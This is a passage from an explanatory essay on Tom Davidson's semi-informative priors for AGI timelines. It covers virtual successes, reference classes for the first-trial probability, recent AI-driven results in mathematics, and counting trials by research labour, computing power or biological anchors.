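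With one virtual success, a hazard rate of 1/N halves after N failures. It takes 100 failures to go from 1/100 to 1/200, and another 200 to get to 1/400. A forecaster who began at 1/10 and has seen ten failures has the same beliefs as one who began at 1/20 and has seen none, and will react the same way to further failures. Starting at 1/300 is the same as starting with Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2, and imagining 298 failed years.

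Doubling a high starting probability raises the forecast by a smaller proportion than doubling a low one, because the 64 failures lower an optimistic forecaster's estimate more. Going from 1/1000 to 1/500 nearly doubles the forecast for 2036 made at the end of 2020, from 1.5% to 2.8%. Going from 1/100 to 1/50 raises it by only about 40%.

### How firmly to hold the starting probability

Two forecasters can both start with a yearly chance of 1/100 and still disagree about how to react to failure. One may be confident that the true chance is close to 1/100, while the other may think it is probably far lower but could be much higher, averaging 1/100. The number of virtual successes captures this difference.

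| Virtual successes | Prior belief that the yearly chance is below 1/1000 | Chance for the first year | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 1/100 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1/100 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 9% | 1/100 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 2% | 1/100 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | almost none | 1/100 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

With 0.1 virtual successes, two thirds of the prior is on yearly chances below 1/1000. The average is still 1/100 because a small part of the prior is on much higher chances, around 1/10. Fifty failures make those higher chances very unlikely, so the estimate falls sharply. With 10 virtual successes, nearly all of the prior is close to 1/100, so fifty failures rule out little of it.

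Davidson chooses between these rows by asking which reaction seems reasonable. If the yearly chance were 1/100, fifty failures in a row would not be very surprising, so dropping to 1/600 is too much, except for someone who knew in advance that AGI was either very easy or very hard. A hundred failures in a row would have a probability of about 37%. That is surprising enough to justify dropping below 1/110, except for someone who had seen many closely similar projects. Davidson's first choice is one virtual success and his second is a half, and he would be surprised if readers wanted values far outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

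The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed Davidson's report, suggested a less intuitive way to choose the number of virtual successes. If AGI clearly belongs to one reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and those cases were all about equally difficult, the forecaster should use more virtual successes. If it could belong to several classes of very different difficulty, the forecaster should use fewer. No past project closely resembles AGI, so this supports a low number, but it doesn't determine how low.

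Davidson also thinks the yearly chance is more likely to be between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000. A prior that reflects this must use at most one virtual success, though Davidson gives this argument little weight. Using exactly one is also convenient because the median wait is then just N − 1.

Davidson rejects specifying the total number of virtual trials instead, though it may seem more natural, because the same total can mean very different things at different starting probabilities. With 20 virtual trials, 20 real failures halve the estimate whether it starts at 1/2 or 1/500, even though 20 failures were almost certain in the second case. (The second estimate falls to 1/1000, which the report misprints as 1/100.) Fixing the number of virtual successes avoids the problem, because each failure then adds the same amount to the denominator whatever the starting probability.

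For a forecaster who starts at 1/300, the number of virtual successes makes little difference to the forecast for 2036 made at the end of 2020. The forecast is 3.6% with half a virtual success, 4.2% with one and 5.1% with ten. The number matters more for a forecaster who starts at 1/100, where the forecasts are 6.4%, 8.9% and 14%. Davidson notes that a forecaster who changes the number of virtual successes may want to change the starting probability too. Someone who thinks AGI has about an even chance of arriving within a century needs a starting probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success, but closer to 1/50 with half of one. The forecasts for 2036 are then 8.9% and 8.0% respectively.

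The gap is wider for later dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

### The two extremes

As the number of virtual successes grows, n/v shrinks toward zero, and in the limit the hazard rate stays at 1/N however many trials fail. The forecaster is then certain of the yearly chance, and the time of the first success follows a geometric distribution. With a yearly chance of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is 5.2%. Davidson finds 1/300 reasonable at the outset, but not after 10,000 years of failed effort, when a forecaster using the geometric distribution would still give the same yearly chance.

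A long enough run of failures produces the opposite extreme for any finite v. Once n/v is much larger than N, the starting probability hardly matters and the hazard rate is close to v/n. The chance that n years of failure continue until year x is then approximately

(n/x)^v

This is the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen used, with v in place of their α. They applied it from the beginning, but in Davidson's model it applies only once a project has lasted much longer than expected. At 1/300, 70 years is far too short, because the failures have only raised the denominator from 300 to 370.

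The power law leaves a real chance of extremely long waits. With a starting probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With half a virtual success, these chances rise to 33% and 12%. Fewer virtual successes make the distribution fall faster at first but more slowly in the tail, and a forecaster cannot get a different combination by adjusting v.

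### How low can failure push a forecast?

Davidson concludes that decades of failed attempts to build AGI are a weak argument that it is very unlikely to come soon. In this model, a probability well below 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

With one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 5% only if the first-trial probability is below 1/241, which means an initial median wait of at least 240 years. At that threshold, the chance of AGI within sixteen years would have been only 6.3% even without any failures. A forecast below 1% requires a first-trial probability below 1/1521. At 1/1521, the forecast without any failures would have been 1.04%, so the failures over the whole history of AI research lower it by 0.04 percentage points.

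A forecaster who was almost certain that AGI would arrive in the first year learns as much from failure as the model allows. With one virtual success, 64 failures lower this forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 to 20%, the highest that any starting probability can produce after those failures. Failure is therefore good evidence against great confidence that AGI is near, but failure alone cannot make AGI by 2036 very unlikely.

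This result depends on the number of virtual successes. For the same extreme optimist, the forecast is 11% with half a virtual success, 5.5% with a quarter and 2.2% with a tenth. With fewer than about 0.23 virtual successes, the 64 failures push any forecaster below 5%, however optimistic they were at the start. Davidson's conclusion therefore relies on the earlier judgement that such small values make people overreact to failure. That judgement seems right for a forecaster who is sure AGI is possible, but someone who thinks AGI might be impossible, or nearly so, has a reason to react more strongly.

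### Does the chance of success have to stay constant?

The model assumes that the yearly chance of building AGI was the same in 1957 as in 2020, which is hard to believe because researchers build on earlier work and their tools improve. The chance could also change for political reasons, for instance if a government hostile to AI research came to power.

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide called the assumption "obvious nonsense" because it implies that every failed attempt leaves researchers exactly where they were. The commenter argued that the first attempts at any particular invention have essentially no chance, and that the chance stays tiny until people understand the prerequisites, after which success quickly becomes almost inevitable. The commenter accepted that one could describe research as a series of trials, but saw no sensible connection between the chance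 of success on the first trial and the chance on later ones.

Another commenter replied that many models of innovation give each experiment roughly the same chance of success. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments before finding that carbonised cotton thread worked, but it would also have worked if he had tried it first.

The critic answered that Edison's tests came only at the end of the light bulb's development. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb. By the time Edison began, others had produced dozens of working designs, the first of them patented about 40 years earlier. The example supports assuming a constant chance of success over a short period when the prerequisites are already in place, but not over the whole history of an invention, as the model does for AGI.

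Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and gives several replies, the most detailed in an appendix. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020), one of the academic reviewers, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with those in which readers have to search for them.

The simplest reply is to start counting trials later, in 1966 if AGI had no chance in the first ten years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Davidson admits that this is crude, because the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966. A model with several steps produces a gradual rise, and in Davidson's comparisons its yearly chance is within a factor of two of the simpler model's after a few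 decades.

The more fundamental reply, already given to the coin-toss objection, is to start from the distribution over how long AGI will take. Suppose, as the critic does, that AGI is impossible until some particular year and certain in that year, but nobody knows which year. A forecaster could spread belief over the possible years according to the beta-geometric distribution with N = 300. All the forecasts, including the 4.2%, would then be the same as before, even though the actual chance is never constant. The history of the light bulb is therefore compatible with the model's numbers. To change them, the critic needs evidence about when the prerequisites for AGI will be in place, which the isolated forecaster doesn't have.

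A different distribution might be more sensible. Davidson argues that switching would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster kept the same views about how hard AGI looked at the start, how to react to failure, and how fast research will grow. To support this, Davidson compares the usual model with a geometric distribution and a flat one, in which every year has the same chance as judged in 1956. For a starting probability of 1/100, the three forecasts are 8.9%, 15% and 16% respectively.

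The last of these figures is wrong because it leaves out the 64 failures. If someone in 1956 had given each year from 1957 to 2036 a 1% chance of being the year of the first success, the years to 2020 would account for 64% and leave 36% for everything after. Given no success by 2020, the sixteen years to 2036 would get 16 of those 36 points, or 44%, which is five times the usual forecast. At 1/300 per year, the corrected figure is 6.8%, within a factor of two of the usual 4.2%.

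Davidson could fairly reply that a flat distribution breaks the condition about reacting to failure, since it makes success more likely each year that AGI fails to arrive. It also needs a date by which AGI is almost sure to exist, which the isolated forecaster doesn't have. But then different distributions give similar forecasts partly because Davidson has already excluded those that treat failure very differently. This is a fairly small problem at 1/300, because the first 64 years used up so little of the probability, but a much larger one at 1/100.

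A forecaster who does have an end date should not use the beta-geometric distribution. Davidson gives the example of someone who knows that AGI will take at least 10²⁰ computing operations and is 90% confident that it will take no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is one trial, the model with one virtual success puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, close to the bottom of the range. Raising the confidence from 90% to 95% lowers the median to about 10²¹. This happens because the distribution has a long tail, so it can leave so little probability above 10⁴⁰ only if success is very likely in the first few trials.

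## Where could a better starting probability come from?

The first-trial probability affects Davidson's forecast more than any other input, and it must come from outside the model. The hopes of AI's founders are a poor guide. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that some of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work. Davidson instead uses reference classes. Each class gives an estimate of the probability or a limit on it, and the forecaster gives more weight to the classes that resemble AGI more closely.

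### From a track record to a yearly chance

A track record usually tells us what share of projects succeed within some number of years, while the model needs a chance for the first year alone. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within m years is m/(N − 1 + m). If we call that chance q and solve for N, we get

N − 1 = m × (1 − q)/q

N − 1 is the number of years multiplied by the odds against success. Suppose a quarter of comparable projects succeed within 100 years. The odds against success are then 3 to 1, so N − 1 is 300 and the first-trial probability is 1/301, or about 1/300. This is higher than the 1/400 a year we would get by spreading 25% evenly over the century, because the chance of a first success falls each year.

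### Ambitious technologies that worked

The reference class Davidson trusts most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. The evidence is a list of successes in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Physicists took 75 years to go from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to finishing the Standard Model of particle physics in 1970. They took only 15 years to go from not knowing about the strong nuclear force in 1930 to building the first atom bomb. Steam power took 148 years to go from the first commercial engine to supplying 80% of all power in the United States.

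The list has ten entries, but the one on DNA combines understanding how DNA relates to proteins with being able to sequence and edit it. Counting these two milestones separately gives eleven successes, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

If AGI were a typical member of this list, its median wait would be 75 years and its first-trial probability 1/76. Davidson's optimistic estimate is 1/50, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster successes. His conservative estimate of 1/300 allows for the possibility that AGI is more ambitious than anything on the list, that it will take thousands of specialised systems, or that fields reach goals set in advance less often than they make discoveries through open-ended exploration.

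Davidson also sets a lower bound of 1/3000, which corresponds to a 3% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort. A lower value seems unreasonable to Davidson because science has achieved so much in similar periods, most experts think AGI is feasible, and the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist. According to the supplement, however, the brain doesn't prove that a machine can have general intelligence.

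The list leaves out every project that failed. Davidson acknowledges this weakness and divides the conservative estimate by three to correct for it. The supplement doesn't count failures, so the factor of three is a guess. To see what it implies, suppose the eleven successes are typical of successful projects, and that only some fraction of comparable projects ever succeed. Half of the successful ones finish within 75 years, so a comparable project's chance of succeeding within 75 years is half that fraction.

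| Share of comparable projects that ever succeed | Chance of success within 75 years | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 1/76 |
| One half | 25% | 1/226 |
| One third | 17% | 1/376 |
| One tenth | 5% | 1/1426 |

By this calculation, a starting probability of 1/300 means that about 40% of comparable projects eventually succeed, which seems generous for highly ambitious projects in general. Davidson gives two reasons to expect AGI to do better than most. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field sustains its effort, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless goals. Second, experts regard AGI as feasible, which they would not say of many projects that failed. Both reasons have some merit, although people can pursue a hopeless goal for centuries, as the alchemists did.

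The successes also fit the class loosely. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write down the Standard Model, because physicists had not yet discovered most of what it describes. Several entries measure how long a technology took to spread after it was invented, whereas AGI would count as a success as soon as it existed. This second problem matters far less than the missing failures. Removing the entries on steam, electrification, solar power and the spread of computers and the internet leaves the median at 69 years.

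### Two upper limits

If AGI has a high chance of arriving because a serious field is working on it, the same argument should apply to other technologies. Davidson therefore considers all the transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, and supposes that there are ten. A method that implied several of them would arrive every decade would be too optimistic. Expecting fewer than 0.5 arrivals in ten years limits the first-trial probability to at most 1/100, and expecting fewer than 0.25 limits it to at most 1/300.

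Simple arithmetic would give tighter limits than Davidson's. If ten technologies each have a yearly chance p of arriving, we should expect about 100p arrivals in a decade, so p must be below 1/200 in the first case and 1/400 in the second. Davidson's limits of 1/100 and 1/300 make sense if each technology has already been through about a century of failed trials. With one virtual success, 100 failures reduce a starting chance of 1/100 to 1/200, and one of 1/300 to 1/400.

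Davidson thinks this check is highly relevant in principle but gives very little weight to its numbers, which depend directly on how many technologies we count. If we counted twenty instead of ten, the current yearly chance for each would have to be half as large.

Another upper limit comes from how rarely technology has transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that this has happened twice. If every year since farming began, some 12,000 years ago, counted equally, the yearly chance of such a transformation would be about 1 in 6,000. Davidson instead assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which makes modern years count for much more. This gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 130. AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society, so its own chance should be lower.

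This puts a number on the common complaint that AGI would change too much to be realistic. Davidson finds the class somewhat informative, but two events are very little data. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 expected events, which would put the limit between 1/1,100 and 1/36. Davidson also admits that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's. In that case the record contains no examples, and the limit should be lower.

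### Mathematical conjectures

The best data come from mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The group then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for estimating survival times when some patients are still alive. For each age, the method calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age were resolved at that point. Unsolved conjectures therefore stay in the data, unlike failed projects, which drop out of the list of technologies.

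An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 117 gives a yearly chance of 0.59%, or about 1/170, which Davidson uses as the estimate for this class.

The exponential fit assumes a constant yearly chance of success, but in the first-success model each failure lowers the chance. With one virtual success, a starting chance of 1/170 therefore gives a median wait of 169 years, and a forecaster would have to start at 1/118 to match the observed half-life of 117 years. The exponential fit suggests that mathematicians resolve old conjectures at about the same rate as new ones, whereas the first-success model implies that those still open after a century are probably harder. The data include too few very old conjectures to settle which is right.

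Bergal lists several biases in the sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes the rate look too high, or if it was very hard, which makes the rate look too low. Davidson's main reservation is that proving a theorem probably has little in common with building AGI, so he gives this class the least weight even though it has the best data.

### Choosing one number

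| Reference class | Data | First-trial probability | Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is pursuing | 11 successes, median 75 years | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies attempted in 2020 | An assumed ten technologies | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | An assumed two events | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
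| Notable mathematical conjectures | Conjectures on Wikipedia | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson combines these using judgement rather than a formula. Davidson prefers a starting probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives AGI a 1.5% to 9% chance of arriving by 2036, and has a single best guess of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". Davidson calls all the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could choose individual numbers that are higher or lower by a factor of three or more.

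The best guess is the same as the conservative estimate from the list of successful technologies. The other reference classes are compatible with this value but give little reason to prefer it over other values, so the best guess depends mostly on how much to lower the list's estimate to account for the list containing no failures.

Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these. If we count 300 years of modern science for each ambition, that is one success in about 1,800 project-years. This suggests a first-trial probability well below Davidson's range, though above the lower bound of 1/3000.

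This class has the opposite selection bias. An ancient ambition sounds crazy largely because nobody has achieved it. People also wanted for millennia to fly, cure infections and talk to someone on another continent, but we no longer think of those as impossible dreams. Most of the six also lack what made AGI look feasible, since no large scientific field has worked on teleportation or soothsaying with most experts' encouragement. The class does show that some goals stay out of reach for a very long time, but it is no better a sample than the list of successes.

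### What a backtest would need

We could avoid both kinds of selection by starting from a list of ambitious projects drawn up long ago, before anyone knew which would succeed. We would need a definition of success fixed at that time and a record of the years in which researchers worked seriously on each project. We would also have to keep unfinished projects in the count. We could then compare the number of successes with the number that each first-trial probability predicts.

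The list would also have to be fairly long. Among 50 projects, each pursued for 50 years, we should expect about 2 successes if the first-trial probability is 1/1000, 7 if it is 1/300 and 17 if it is 1/100. With only ten projects, we should expect 0.5, 1.4 and 3.4 successes, and chance could easily hide the difference.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on ambitious technologies. Davidson concentrated on building the framework and hoped that others would gather better data.

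Mathematicians often publish lists of open problems, which make something close to a backtest possible. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, tracks several of these lists. The table compares the results with what AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years would predict.

| List | Problems | Period | Resolutions predicted | Resolutions observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems, without nine that are vague, partial or disputed | 19 | 1900 to August 2026 | 10 | 12 |
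| Smale's problems for the next century | 18 | 1998 to August 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry), problems left after 2010 | 65 | 2011 to August 2026 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems, counted as 101 | 101 | 2019 to 2025 | 4 | 13 |

The predictions are within a factor of about three of the results. That is respectable for one rate applied to such different lists, but the test is not fully independent, because some of Hilbert's problems are famous enough to be in the Wikipedia sample too. The fit is worst for Green's list, which Green has revised over the years. Even with good data, the answer can change by a factor of three depending on who chose the problems.

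### When the rate jumps

All these estimates assume the past rate will continue. Until the summer of 2026, mathematics gave little reason to doubt that assumption. The August note found only three problems on these lists that AI had helped resolve that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them. At AI Impacts' rate, mathematicians would have needed ten years to resolve that share. One of the papers proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis using internal Claude models.

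In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the last few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in the history of science. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest in all of mathematics. At a yearly chance of 1/170, we would expect about three of 500 open problems to be resolved each year, so 90 would normally take about thirty years.

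The choice of sample is unlikely to explain the jump. Rates for the older lists of problems differed from AI Impacts' rate by a factor of about three at most, which would still leave ten years' worth of results in one release. But the two samples do differ in ways that affect the comparison. AI Impacts took conjectures from Wikipedia, while the 500 are problems that AI systems rated as important. AI companies have good reason to try important problems first, so the rate for obscure ones may have risen less. AI Impacts also measured time from the year each conjecture was posed, combining resolutions from different centuries. That method works well for testing whether old conjectures are harder than new ones, but it would largely hide a sudden change in a particular year. Such a change is easy to see when the results are released on a single day.

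Adding the new results to the old record would not produce a good estimate either. Suppose mathematicians resolved three problems a year for 30 years and then 90 in a single year. The average over the whole period is 5.8 a year, nearly twice the old rate but only about a fifteenth of the new one. Using the last year alone could overestimate the future rate, because the AI systems may have solved the easier problems first, in which case the remaining ones will take longer.

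Results in other fields were mixed. The August note reports that disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. But it reports no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year. AI research resembles improving algorithms at least as much as it resembles proving theorems, so the jump in mathematics doesn't show that the yearly chance of AGI has risen by a similar factor. However, the public record would not include any improvements that AI companies kept secret.

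The forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 can keep 1/170, because it describes how quickly people resolved conjectures without AI, and the thought experiment's rules don't allow the forecaster to use what AI systems have since achieved. But the jump undermines the assumption that every calendar year offers the same chance of success. OpenAI's results took about three hours of computing each on average, so a single year can now include far more attempts at famous problems than mathematicians could once have made in decades.

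## What counts as an attempt, and from what date?

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1957, with far better computers. A forecaster can count research labour or computing power instead. This adds more past failures, which lowers the forecast, but also more future attempts, which raises it. Davidson's central forecast for 2036 is 4% when he counts calendar years, 8% when he counts research labour and 15% when he counts computing power.

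### Counting research labour

Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years put into AI so far. If a trial were instead a fixed amount of work, such as one researcher-year, most of the trials up to 2036 would still have been ahead in 2020, which is how Laplace's rule gave the 71% mentioned earlier.

The argument for percentages starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

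dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects today's researchers. Earlier discoveries make them more productive if φ is positive, but if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find and each researcher achieves less.

Davidson follows Jones in assuming that φ is below 1. Otherwise a growing number of researchers would make technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, but the rate of improvement stayed roughly constant. Adding up the equation over time then gives, once the earliest years no longer matter,

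A ∝ R^(1/(1 − φ))

where R is the total researcher-years so far. If φ is one half, A grows as the square of R, so each 1% rise in total research improves the technology by about 2%. If φ is −1, each 1% rise improves it by about half a percent. Whatever the value of φ, equal percentage rises in research bring equal percentage improvements in technology.

The model also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson admits that this assumption is not trivial, because one could instead give the same chance to each absolute improvement. He uses percentages because we don't know even the order of magnitude of the research required. Someone that uncertain should think each doubling of total research is about equally likely to produce AGI, whatever the starting total.

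The first-trial probability for this unit comes from the one chosen for calendar years. Davidson assumes that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, the forecast should match the one based on calendar years. We can therefore call a year of 4.3% growth an ordinary year of research and convert everything into ordinary years.

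If AI research grows by 11% a year, each calendar year contains as many trials as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as 159 failures, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40 further attempts. With a starting chance of 1/300 per ordinary year and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

| Yearly growth in AI research | Ordinary years in one calendar year | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/300 | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/100 |
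|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 4.3% | 1 | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% | 11% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 7.9% | 13% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% | 15% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% | 16% |

Each increase in the growth rate adds less to the forecast, because steady growth since 1956 increases the number of past failures as well as the number of future attempts. No growth rate can raise the forecast above 16/80, or 20%.

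Both growth rates are uncertain. The 11% comes from growth in the number of peer-reviewed AI papers over the twenty years before 2019, and other sources suggest 3% to 21%. If a typical field grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the central forecast falls to 5.1%. Applying the 11% to the whole period since 1956 is also questionable. If AI research had grown by 4.3% a year until 2020 and by 11% afterwards, the forecast would be about 6%, because faster hiring takes years to have much effect on a total that has built up slowly.

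A count of human researchers may also miss a growing part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, largely by delegating work to AI systems. Code is a poor measure of research, so this doesn't mean each engineer should count as eight researchers. But if AI systems do some of the research, the total amount of research is growing faster than the number of people.

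### Choosing a start date

Any count of failures needs a start date. Davidson looks for a date before which failure tells us very little about the chance of success afterwards. His main choice is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Alternatives include 1945, when the first digital computer was built, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would automate all of it.

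The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2020, with calendar years as trials.

| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The tiny figures for 5000 BC come from counting a year in ancient Egypt as an attempt equal to the year 2020. Technology advanced far more slowly then, so Davidson gives ancient years less weight. He tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth, and by growth in French income per person, which stands in for technological progress at the frontier. In each case, the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial, and the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 count as 168, 220 or 139 trials.

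With these weights, moving the start date to 5000 BC lowers the forecast from 4.2% to about 3% if the first-trial probability is 1/300. It lowers the forecast from Laplace's rule much more, from 20% to between 5% and 7%. Arguing for an ancient start date amounts to arguing that AGI should have seemed harder in 1956, because extra failures have the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 followed by 139 failures before 1956 gives the same forecasts as starting in 1956 at 1/439.

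Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 yearly failures. This raises the forecast most for someone who thought success likely on the first trial, because those failures had lowered their estimate substantially, while they barely affected a pessimist's. The highest forecasts therefore combine a late start with a high first-trial probability. The effect is larger when trials are measured in units that count more failures over the same period. With Davidson's high-end inputs, starting in 2000 raises the forecast from 9% to 12% using calendar years, but from 15% to 25% using research labour. Using computing power, the high-end forecast reaches 28%.

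Davidson picks 2000 because that is roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a central estimate of what it takes to match the human brain. If AGI needs that much computing power, earlier attempts would have failed however easy the rest of the problem is. The argument is reasonable, but similar ones are easy to find after the fact. A forecaster who moves the start date whenever researchers discover a missing ingredient will always have a short record of failures and will never learn much from them. The hardware argument avoids this problem only if the brain estimate is sound, and a forecaster who has been in isolation since 1956 isn't supposed to use comparisons with the brain.

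### Counting computing power

For computing power, a trial is a 1% rise in the amount used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson would rather count all the computing power that goes into AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

The starting probability now depends on how much computing power counts relative to research. Davidson bases his estimate on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings. Over a similar period, total researcher-years would have doubled about once at 11% growth a year. Davidson therefore treats five doublings of the largest training run as equivalent to one doubling of total research. A tenfold rise in the largest run then counts as about eleven ordinary years.

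The count begins with $1 worth of computing in 1956, because percentage increases cannot start from zero. Beginning with $100 instead would add only about two percentage points to the forecast. By 2020, the price of computing had fallen by eleven factors of ten. Spending on the largest run had risen to about $4.6 million, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which adds another 6.7 factors of ten. The total of 17.7 counts as about 193 failures, three times the number of calendar years.

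Davidson expects computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. A conservative assumption is that the largest run by then will cost $100 million, and an aggressive one is that it will cost $100 billion. (He mistakenly labels one table of results for the aggressive case "$100 million".) These assumptions allow for 37 and 69 further attempts. Starting at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

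37 / (299 + 193 + 37) ≈ 7%

in the conservative case and about 12% in the aggressive one.

The results depend heavily on how many doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. If one is enough, the two forecasts become 13% and 22%. If it takes ten, they fall to 4.4% and 8.1%. The number of virtual successes also matters more than it did when each calendar year counted as a trial, because there are more failures to update on. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers Davidson's high-end forecast from 22% to 13%.

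### Anchors from biology

Davidson also tries setting the starting probability by comparison with biology, though he admits that this departs from the spirit of the exercise. He uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the human brain. Two weeks is about 10⁶ seconds, so running a brain for that long takes about 10²¹ operations. The argument is that developers would need to run an AGI for at least two weeks to fix its faults, so AGI is impossible with fewer operations than that. Running a brain for thirty years takes about 10²⁴ operations. For evolution, Davidson uses Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations, which covers the computation in the nervous systems of all animals.

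He builds two first-success models from these numbers. The lifetime anchor starts in 1956 and gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time the largest run reaches 10²⁴ operations. The evolutionary anchor starts at 10²¹ operations and gives AGI an even chance by 10⁴¹. The earlier formula for one virtual success still applies, but each trial is a tenfold increase in operations, and M, the number of these increases from the start to the even-chance point, replaces N − 1.

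The evolutionary anchor requires far more computing power than the lifetime anchor, yet its forecasts are higher, at 13% and 22% under the two spending assumptions, compared with 8.9% and 16%. M is similar in both models, at 20 steps for evolution and about 18 for a lifetime. But GPT-3 was only about 2.5 steps beyond the evolutionary model's starting point of 10²¹, compared with 17.7 steps beyond the lifetime model's starting point in 1956. Most of the difference in the forecasts therefore comes from the start date.

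Someone who thinks that repeating all of evolution's work would almost certainly be enough may find an even chance by 10⁴¹ too low, though it is disputed whether evolution's success is a fair guide. Davidson chose these odds partly to be conservative. A first-success model also handles badly the belief that some amount of computation would almost certainly be enough, as the earlier example with 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ operations illustrated, so someone who holds that belief needs another kind of prior.

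### When failure makes the next step more likely

A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each tenfold increase in the effort required to solve a problem. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) sought a way to estimate the value of each dollar spent on research when the problem's difficulty is unknown. A related post for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, explains the prior, with examples that include economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and machine superintelligence.

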